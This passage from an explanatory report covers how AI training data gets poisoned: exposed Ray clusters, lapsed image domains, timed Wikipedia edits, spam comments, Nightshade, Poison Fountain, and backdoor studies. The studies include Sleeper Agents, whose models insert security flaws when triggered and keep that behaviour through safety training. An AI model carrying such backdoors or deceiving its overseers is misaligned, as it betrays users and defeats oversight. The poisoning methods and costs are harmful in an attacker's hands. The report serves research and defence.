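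Because of the argument over responsibility, the public catalogue of software flaws marks the missing login, CVE-2023-48022, as "disputed", which means that its maintainers take no side. Oligo found that many scanning tools ignore disputed entries, so a company could scan its systems regularly without learning of the problem. Oligo also pointed to deployment templates and an official guide that made the dashboard listen on all of the machine's network connections. A user who followed them on a computer connected to the internet might have opened the cluster to strangers without making any further mistake.

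In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo's second report, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) write that the number of exposed servers had grown from a few thousand to more than 200,000 by November 2025. Some of these were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the total as vulnerable or compromised, so the figure is not a count of victims. A new group of attackers was again mining cryptocurrency and used each captured cluster to search for others. To avoid notice, the group limited its programs to about 60% of a machine's processing power. On one server, the researchers found 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. The attackers had also stolen a password that gave them full control of a company's production database, including the ability to change records. Lumelsky and Elbaz discuss the possible theft of models, but neither of Oligo's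 reports describes altered training data.

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, introduced a login that users had to switch on themselves. On the same day, the company VulnCheck registered the "off" setting as a new vulnerability. Six days later the entry was void. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), a record in the US National Vulnerability Database, explains that the setting was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and that the entry conflicted with the one from 2023. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a record in a database of flaws in open-source software, shows that the older entry was still marked "disputed" in August 2026.

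Another flaw weakened the case for relying on network isolation alone. In versions of Ray before 2.52.0, a malicious web page could run commands through a copy of Ray on the visitor's computer, even if that copy was not open to the internet. On 17 August CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. Saglam explained that the new login would block such an attack because the page cannot read or guess the token that serves as the password. He called isolation and authentication complementary and said that Anyscale was working to switch the login on by default.

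Ray's documentation now describes that change. Version 2.59 turns on the login for most single-machine clusters, and version 2.61 extends it to all clusters. All users and machines in a cluster share one token, which never expires and is sent as readable text over an unencrypted connection. The login keeps strangers out, but a contractor who leaves with the token can still get in until the owner restarts the cluster with a new one. The shared token also can't be used to identify who submitted a job.

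Anyscale's argument in 2023 had some merit, because its documentation told users to keep Ray on a protected network and the victims had not done so. But this warning did not protect people who had never read it, and the company has since adopted the default its critics wanted.

### DeepSeek's open database

A database without a login can create the same fault after a model is in use. In January 2025 Wiz examined the public systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a database that anyone could open. One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, with users' conversations, secret keys and technical details in plain text. The database also accepted commands to change its contents. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it.

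Wiz deliberately ran only queries that listed what was in the database. It therefore demonstrated a leak and reported control over the database, but did not test how far that control went. Its account contains no evidence that anyone altered training data or that DeepSeek trained models on this table. But other operators may well build training sets from conversation logs, and an open log database would let outsiders read those logs and add fake conversations to them.

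The owner could have prevented this by requiring a login and accepting connections only from the company's own network. Separate accounts would also have helped, by letting the program that records conversations add entries but not edit old ones, and letting analysts only read them. Removing secret keys from the logs would have stopped the leak from giving access to other systems.

### Learning from user feedback

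Some systems deliberately let anyone with an account add to their training data, by automatically including conversations or users' ratings in the next training set. Microsoft's chatbot Tay may have failed in this way in 2016. Requiring a login does not solve the problem, because the attacker is a legitimate user.

Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute makes the attack harder. Suppose 100,000 honest users send an average of ten ratings a month, or a million in all. An attacker who sends 2,000 ratings from each of 50 accounts adds 100,000, about 9% of the total. If the operator accepts at most 20 ratings per account, and few honest users exceed that, the same 50 accounts add only 1,000 ratings, or 0.1%. The attacker would need 5,000 accounts to get back to 9%. That may be feasible if accounts are free, so the operator also has to make false accounts difficult to create.

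NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the full text of the joint guidance CISA announced that May, treats feedback as training data. The agencies want operators to protect feedback to the same standard and to retest the model whenever new feedback is added. In practice that means holding new feedback until someone has checked a sample, and keeping the previous model so the operator can return to it.

### Test environments with internet access

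Before releasing a model that can run programs and use tools, developers test it in a closed environment. If the network settings let traffic out, the model can contact real systems, and a model whose task is to break into a practice server might attack a stranger's server. If the settings let in outside pages, those pages can influence the model's behaviour and spoil the test. If the developer later trains on records of the test, text from those pages also enters the training data.

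Developers can block all outgoing connections by default and allow only those the test needs. They should also try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before each test, because the network may not enforce a written rule. The environment should hold no working credentials for other systems, so a gap in the network rules does less damage.

### The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners

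The foreign agencies behind the guidance came from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA addressed it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, and encouraged them to review it. The guidance recommends ten general controls:

1. Use reliable sources and record the provenance of the data.
2. Check with hashes that nobody has altered the data in storage or in transit.
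3. Have the person who makes a change sign it digitally.
4. Process the data on trusted, isolated computers.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access accordingly.
6. Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing.
7. Store data on certified devices.
8. Use techniques that protect privacy, such as replacing real personal details with realistic false ones.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
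10. Repeat the risk assessment regularly.

Encryption and secure deletion mainly prevent leaks. An intruder who uses a valid account can still change encrypted data, because the system decrypts it for that account. Provenance records, hashes and signatures protect better against poisoning.

For provenance, NSA and its partners recommend a signed ledger to which people can add entries but in which they cannot edit old ones. One common design links each entry to the one before it:

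hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is a hash function and hᵢ is the hash stored with entry i. Editing an old entry changes its hash and therefore every later hash. An intruder who controlled the whole ledger could recalculate all the hashes, so the owner has to keep a signed copy of the latest one somewhere else. Before each training run, the owner checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the entire database.

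The earlier bank example, in which somebody used a former contractor's account to relabel 900 repaid loans as defaults, shows how the controls work together. If the bank had closed the account on the contractor's last day, the intruder could not have used it. Even with the account open, a hash of the original file would not match the altered file, and the ledger would show 900 changes from one account along with the old labels, which the bank could restore. A signature would help only if the bank had cancelled the contractor's signing key. Otherwise all 900 changes would carry a valid signature and training would go ahead.

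A current employee with permission to change labels could pass all of these checks. The signature identifies the employee afterwards but doesn't prove that the new labels are correct. A bank could require a second person to approve large batches of changes, or compare a sample of the changes with its payment records.

Buyers of data and finished models depend on their suppliers for much of this. The agencies suggest that buyers demand a formal certificate that the supplier's data contain no known compromised material. A supplier who has not detected a poisoning attack can honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only known compromises.

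The advice on recognising an attack is weaker. According to the guidance, gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to indicate data drift, and abrupt changes an attacker. An operator who followed this rule could mistake a gradual attack, such as those that Barreno's and Zhan's groups studied, for drift. The guidance also recommends automatic filters for unusual records, but Koh and colleagues found that an attacker can design poisoned data to pass them.

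### Access failures compared with public data

After finding DeepSeek's exposed database, Wiz argued that futuristic threats get too much attention, while the real dangers often come from such basic failures. The incidents support this for leaks and stolen computing power. Intruders entered Ray clusters in large numbers and needed no knowledge of machine learning to profit from them. Wiz and Oligo sell protection against such failures, so they have reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft confirmed the storage link and CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting Ray.

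These incidents are poor evidence of how often poisoning occurs. Most intruders probably prefer mining because it pays immediately, whereas a poisoner has to understand what the victim's model will do and wait for its release. Mining is also easier to detect because it occupies processors and leaves programs running, while a changed label looks like any other label. The published investigations concentrated on exposed files, running programs and stolen keys. None describes comparing the training data with a clean copy, the check most likely to reveal a careful change.

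Even perfect configuration would not stop attackers from poisoning data at its source. Developers of large models collect much of their training data from public websites, and an attacker who owns a website can change its content without breaking into anyone's system. The NSA and its partners estimate that an attacker could buy enough lapsed web addresses to poison some public image collections for between $60 and $1,000.

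Which danger matters more therefore depends on where the training data come from. A bank that trains on its own loan records should first find out who can write to them, because an outsider has few other ways to change many records. A developer who trains on web data needs the same controls for its storage and clusters, but these protect the data only after they are collected. Hashes help if the publisher of a collection recorded them while the pages were still sound. A developer who gathers pages directly has no earlier trusted copy to compare them with, and the agencies advise organisations that cannot check such data properly not to use them for now.

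## 2023–2026: How planted web pages reach a training set

For years, developers who trained models on web data relied on its volume for protection. They couldn't check hundreds of millions of images by hand, but a dataset that large also seemed impossible to poison. Attackers of image classifiers usually needed to control several per cent of the training data, and even 1% of 400 million images is four million. Developers also knew that large neural networks tolerate many random errors, so they collected as much data as they could and accepted the errors.

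Unlike random errors, the errors an attacker plants all push the model towards the same mistake. By 2021 researchers had compromised some image models by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training examples. Their experiments began with the poison already in the training set, so they didn't show how an outsider would get it there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an outsider could do this.

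### Lists of addresses

Many of the largest image collections are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption, because storing and republishing the images would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Users download the images themselves, perhaps years after the publisher looked at them. If a website's owner has let its domain name lapse in the meantime, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the same addresses. The buyer can't change the captions, which are part of the published list.

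Carlini and colleagues checked ten such collections for lapsed domain names that were for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the widely used LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. That is the lower end of the range the NSA and its partners later gave. Older collections were generally more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. On COYO-700M's release day, a buyer could have taken over 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because the list had taken nearly a year to compile and some names had already lapsed.

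This attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many people still did, the researchers bought six expired domain names for each collection and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted only visitors who requested nearly all the listed addresses on those domains. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

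"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also tested whether so little poisoned data would matter when the attacker couldn't choose the captions. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. All the images came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 altogether. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time.

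Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had already done this. They looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. The only match in one collection belonged to a speculator showing advertisements, and a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M contained nothing that looked malicious.

The remedy is the same hash check that protects model files. The publisher records a hash of each image, and the download program discards any image that has changed since. After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of six of the ten collections adopted this check. The researchers also added it as an option to the most popular download program. Three collections released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

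However, a hash also changes when a website resizes or recompresses a picture. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of them probably harmless. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep more, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it.

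### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Vandalism on Wikipedia can end up in training data even though editors often undo it within minutes. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers train on complete snapshots that it publishes twice a month. The program that makes a snapshot works through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an outsider can estimate when it will reach a particular article and edit the article shortly beforehand. The snapshot keeps the change even if an editor undoes it soon afterwards.

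From earlier snapshots, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be captured to within about half an hour. They also found that editors took more than an hour to undo about a third of the past changes that were reversed. From these results, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The estimate was higher for 22 of 35 other languages, and reached 25.3% for one. They tested this only on records of past edits and changed no articles. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, so a real attacker would reach far fewer articles than estimated, though one targeting only a few wouldn't need to reach that many.

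Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, which would make it hard to predict when a given article will be copied. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. The researchers estimate that editors undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would remove most of the vandalism that now gets through. Neither measure helps against a false statement that no editor notices.

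### Comments on other people's pages

Both attacks depend on a source that the attacker can identify in advance. Language models learn mostly from far more varied text. In Dolma 3, an open training dataset, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents, and 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anyone who owns a website can publish material for such an archive to collect, as state propaganda networks do. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who owns no website and leaves comments on other people's. This attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will use and has no access to the training.

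The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds is the product of three probabilities:

P(page accepts comments) × P(text is extracted) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them. They also replaced the comments in saved pages with short questions and answers, then ran a standard program that strips menus and other clutter from a page and keeps the text. The planted text survived 71.9% of the time.

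Filtering removed far more. The researchers used the filters from Dolma 3, which accept or reject whole pages. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% overall. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages survived, so the poison did not cause most of the loss. For the same reason, survival did not significantly improve when the researchers had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters.

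The product is about 0.13%. Souly and co-workers found in 2025 that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a language model. At 0.13%, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get that many into the training set. Most of these attempts would end at a page with no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which automated spam could easily do.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. An attacker would reach 0.13% only by attempting every page in the archive, so the figure is better read as an upper limit than as the size of a likely attack.

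The estimate may be too high for other reasons. Graf's group posted nothing on real websites, because that could have harmed the sites' users. Instead, it posted comments on private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, and confirmed that the text reached the extracted page. However, a private copy with default settings has no moderator, and a saved page doesn't show whether its owner blocks automated posts. In a larger count of pages with comment software, only 23% appeared to accept comments from people without an account. If the same share applied here, an attacker who didn't register would have to go through about 820,000 pages to reach 250 documents. Commercial developers may use stricter or looser filters than Dolma 3.

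### Why advertisements fail, and what rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Advertising looks like an even easier way to plant text, since anyone can pay an advertising network to put it on thousands of sites. But a simple crawler saves only an empty slot, which the visitor's browser fills later by running a program. The researchers then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs such programs. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% of all slots held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. About 6% contained readable text, which consisted of automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it from an advertiser.

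Developers could deliberately treat comments in a similar way, by removing them before filtering or filtering them more strictly, though they would lose some useful discussion. Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages on which anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what strangers have added. Website owners can help by requiring an account or limiting how often one visitor can post. Since 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress, a change to WordPress would have a large effect.

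Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this rewriting on four kinds of poison, using at least 250 pages for each.

| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled answers after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repetition of earlier instructions after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
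| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claims that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting works well against poison that depends on exact characters but does little against a fluent false claim, because a faithful paraphrase repeats the claim. The harmful answers also remained in 70% of cases, even though rewriting had mostly removed the trigger meant to elicit them.

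### Teaching a model to prefer one company

Graf and colleagues therefore chose company preferences for their training experiment. The poison promoted Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They mixed the poison into the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then instruction-tuned each model, which means training it further on example conversations, and included no poison at this stage.

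The researchers measured a model's preference by comparing the probabilities it gave to two versions of an answer that differed only in having the companies' names swapped. The score is the share of comparisons in which the favoured company's version got the higher probability, so a model with no preference would score about 50%. Poison rates here are shares of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, relative to a clean model of the same size.

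| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning | Share of the 0.1% effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Before tuning, the larger models were more sensitive to small amounts of poison. One poisoned token in 100,000 shifted the largest model by 11 points. Tuning removed most of the effect from the two largest models. The remaining effect in the 1.3-billion-parameter model hardly depended on the amount of poison, with shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences this small could be due to chance.

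The poison in the table was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Plain text worked almost as well before tuning, but its effect on the largest model was gone after tuning (−0.3 points). The test only compared prepared answers, so it didn't measure what a model would write if a user asked which car to buy.

This experiment used much more poison than 250 documents. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poisoning rate amounts to about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length that Graf and colleagues planted in saved pages. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to plant that many. Planting comments therefore looks practical for an attack that needs a few hundred documents, but much less so for changing how favorably a large model describes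 a company, especially if tuning then removes most of the change.

### Nightshade

Some people poison web data openly, as a protest or to protect their own work. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago made for artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observed in *Nightshade* that only a small part of a generator's training data concerns any one subject. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, about 0.1% of the captions mentioned dogs and 0.04% fantasy. To corrupt what a generator has learned about dogs, an attacker has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs and closely related subjects, so the attack may not need the millions of images the researchers had first assumed.

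Nightshade attacks image generators with the method that Shafahi and colleagues had used on classifiers. It alters a picture so that it still looks like a dog to a person but resembles a cat in the generator's internal representation. Shan and colleagues tested it by updating Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, with 100,000 new images. When 100 of those images were poisoned, 85% of the pictures the generator produced for the poisoned word showed something else. With 200, 96% did. The poisoning also affected related words such as "puppy".

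After the researchers poisoned 250 words with 100 images each, the generator produced poor pictures for every request. Those 25,000 poisoned images would make up a fifth of the training data if the clean part was again 100,000 images.

The figure of 100 images also applies only to a small update. When Shan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data, they needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the subject. A developer who trained from scratch on all 600 million images would have about 600,000 images of dogs, so an attacker would need at least 12,000 poisoned ones. The attacker would need fewer for rare subjects and styles.

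Simple filters did not stop the attack. A filter for mismatched captions and images caught 47% of the poisoned images but also rejected 10% of the clean ones, and the generator still learned the false association from the poisoned images that remained. Replacing all the captions with automatically generated ones reduced the attack success rate by less than six percentage points. The researchers thought a filter built specifically to detect Nightshade might work better, but they did not test one.

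Shan and colleagues justify Nightshade by arguing that artists have no other means of enforcement. A website can ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary and the artist has no reliable way of checking it. Nightshade makes ignoring the request risky. Developers can avoid the altered pictures by respecting the request or filtering them out, and both choices keep the pictures out of training, as the artist wanted. Shan and colleagues hoped that this would push companies towards paying for licences. People downloaded the program 250,000 times in its first five days.

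### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, has a broader aim. Futurism described it as an attempt to sabotage AI models by feeding bad training data to AI companies' crawlers. The project asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to this data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. The data includes code that looks normal but contains logical errors, as 24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’* explains. The organisers cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and argue that regulation is too slow for a technology that is already public.

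Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* traces the idea to the 250-document experiment, which the AI company Anthropic had described in a paper the previous October. The claim that employees of large US AI companies are behind the project comes from an anonymous source who spoke to The Register, a technology news site.

TechRadar objected that such poison usually hurts others besides its target, and that companies filter and clean their data before training. 24sata raised legal and ethical doubts and expected the poisoning to harm everyone who relies on search engines and automatic summaries. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that models can often be manipulated, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

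The objection about harm to others is much stronger against Poison Fountain than against Nightshade. An artist's altered picture affects only the developers who take it, but Poison Fountain's faulty code could end up in the work of programmers who had no part in the dispute. It may also harm the wrong developers. Graf and colleagues note that open projects publish their sources and filters, which helps attackers get past the filters, and that poison can more easily saturate the web in less widely used languages.

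The public successes that supporters can point to don't show that anyone has poisoned a production model's training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who made up a hot-dog-eating championship on his own website and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Companies don't normally retrain and release a large model that quickly, so the chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up while answering.

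Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on generators they trained or updated themselves, and no comparable test of Poison Fountain appears to be public. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an article from the technology site MakeUseOf, concludes that nobody can prove these tools work broadly. Most large AI companies rarely comment on them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, but that doesn't show that any of the material survived filtering or changed a model. The companies could measure the effect by training a second model without the suspect pages, but that would be expensive, and they have little reason to publish the result.

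## 2024–2026: How much poison a language model needs and whether it survives later training

An attacker may be able to plant a few hundred comments on the web, but whether they endanger a large language model depends on whether the amount of poison needed grows with the training set. If the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, models become harder to poison as their training sets grow, since 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set doesn't provide this protection and gives the attacker more places to plant them.

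The poison's effect also has to survive later training. After pretraining, the first training on a very large body of text, developers put a model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They usually choose the post-training data carefully, and outsiders can seldom add to it. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use "persistence" for how well an attack continues to affect a model under new conditions, such as further training on clean data.

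### Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data

Because pretraining is expensive, researchers had mostly poisoned only the later stages of training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned the pretraining data and then checked what remained after post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of those tokens (100 million) and was inserted at random positions. It imitated conversations in the formats of five public chat models, all different from the format the trained models later used.

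Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. The researchers called an attack persistent if the model still differed measurably from a clean one after both steps.

| What the attacker wanted | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless output | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
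| Repetition of private text in the prompt | Yes | More leaked than with a handwritten request to a clean model, except at the smallest size |
| Answers to harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preference for a product, or a chosen factual error | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

Without the trigger, the models with the first backdoor produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

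The third attack failed, but the trigger often made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models had too little training to combine the trigger with a coherent harmful answer. If so, a more capable model might learn the backdoor properly, and the failure here is little evidence that such a model would resist the attack.

The researchers then lowered the poison rate for the gibberish attack, which they chose because it was the strongest. The attack still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens. They did not test the other three attacks at lower rates.

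Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the training data. Carlini's group had estimated that timed edits could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data for the open OLMo models, so such edits could poison about 0.27% of it. But Wikipedia's share varies greatly between datasets. It is 0.067% of documents in the newer Dolma 3, so the same edits would reach only about 0.004%. That would be too little for the main experiment, though possibly enough to make a model produce gibberish.

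### False medical claims

Fluent medical falsehoods may be harder to recognise than gibberish. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The false material made up 0.001% of the data, according to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Models trained on the poisoned dataset gave 4.8% more harmful completions to prompts meant to elicit harm, but scored the same as before on standard language benchmarks.

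A 4.8% increase is small compared with the effect of a backdoor that works almost every time. But a planted falsehood needs no trigger, so it can reach anyone who asks about the subject.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's output instead of the model. Their method uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. When a model writes that a drug treats a disease, the method looks for that relationship in the graph and flags the output if it can't find it. In their test, the method caught 91.9% of the harmful outputs, and 81.3% of the outputs it flagged were harmful.

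The check works the same way whether a falsehood comes from poison or from an ordinary mistake, but it can also flag a true claim that is too new to be in the graph. In the test, 81.3% of its alarms were correct, and that share would fall if harmful outputs were rarer. If half of the tested outputs were harmful, the check must have wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. In a clinic where one output in 100 was harmful, only about 4% of the check's alarms would then be correct.

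### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, studied whether developers can remove a backdoor from a model, but not how poison enters the training data. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave badly when a trigger appeared, for example by inserting security flaws into code. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors, which were especially persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

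Zhang and colleagues objected that these backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. It is unclear how an outsider would get that kind of access. Their own backdoor for harmful requests, planted during pretraining, did not survive ordinary safety training. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that developers can't count on safety training to remove a backdoor the model has learned thoroughly, but not whether planted web pages could teach a model one that well.

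### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the amount of poison an attack needs should be measured as a percentage of the training data. Developers generally train larger models on more data, and a common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Zhang's group had trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so its experiment could not show what happens when the model and its training set grow together.

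Souly's group pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and data, the group trained models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each amount, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor again made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

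The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the 250 used in the successful attack totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares those 250 documents with the number needed to supply 0.001% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.001% |
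|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The percentage of poisoned data did not decide the outcome. In the smallest model, 100 poisoned documents failed even though they made up 0.0014% of the tokens, nearly nine times the share of the 250 documents that succeeded in the largest model.

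Zhang's earlier experiment also fits this pattern. In Zhang's models, one million poisoned tokens worked, but 100,000 did not clearly work. In Souly's, 420,000 worked and 168,000 did not. A threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens would be consistent with both results, though they are only roughly comparable because the documents and measures differed.

### Why more clean data did not dilute the poison

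Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. A larger model sees more clean text between poisoned documents, which could weaken what it has learned from them. But larger models also learn more from each example, so they need fewer repetitions. The attack may also benefit because nothing in the clean data contradicts the trigger, as in the BadNets experiments.

Larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples can't be the whole explanation, because the 600-million-parameter model needed no more poisoned examples when trained on 24 billion tokens than on 6 billion.

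Souly's group then tested a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, rather than starting from scratch, and varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more of them when many came in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update of its parameters. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If an attacker's documents are scattered through a huge training set, they produce those separate updates automatically.

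### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Outside contractors may supply fine-tuning data, and one of them could be an attacker. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so that the model would keep refusing in ordinary use. Raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

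They fitted a formula to the results, in which β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in one of 100,000 (0.034%). Souly's group warned that many other formulas would fit the same results, so this one can't reliably predict what happens in much larger datasets.

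The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo for the language-switching backdoor, they needed 90 poisoned examples to get a success rate above 80% at a low learning rate, but only 20 when the learning rate was 16 times higher. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number needed barely changes with the amount of clean data, not that 250 documents, or any other number, is enough for every attack and training method.

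### What further clean training removes

The backdoors faded when training continued without poison. In the Pythia model, their success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further updates. It started close to 100% in every version, but fell faster in some than in others, depending on how the poison had been mixed into the data. In Llama, when all the poison came at the beginning, the success rate dropped almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

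Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training for the language-switching backdoor by training the models to answer in English even when the question was in German. One hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. These examples taught almost the opposite of the backdoor's behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't prepare examples that counter it this directly, so the same amount of general safety training might weaken it much less.

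Souly's group did not put its 72 pretrained models through realistic post-training. The experiment therefore shows how much poison can plant a gibberish backdoor, but not how much would still affect a finished chatbot. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model probably has. If 250 documents were still enough for a training set of ten trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.000004% of it. No one has tested whether such a small share would work.

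### Agents that run commands

A backdoor that makes a chatbot produce gibberish is a nuisance, but a backdoor in an agent, a language model that can take actions such as running commands on a computer, could do more damage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent issue a command that runs a program of the attacker's choice in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

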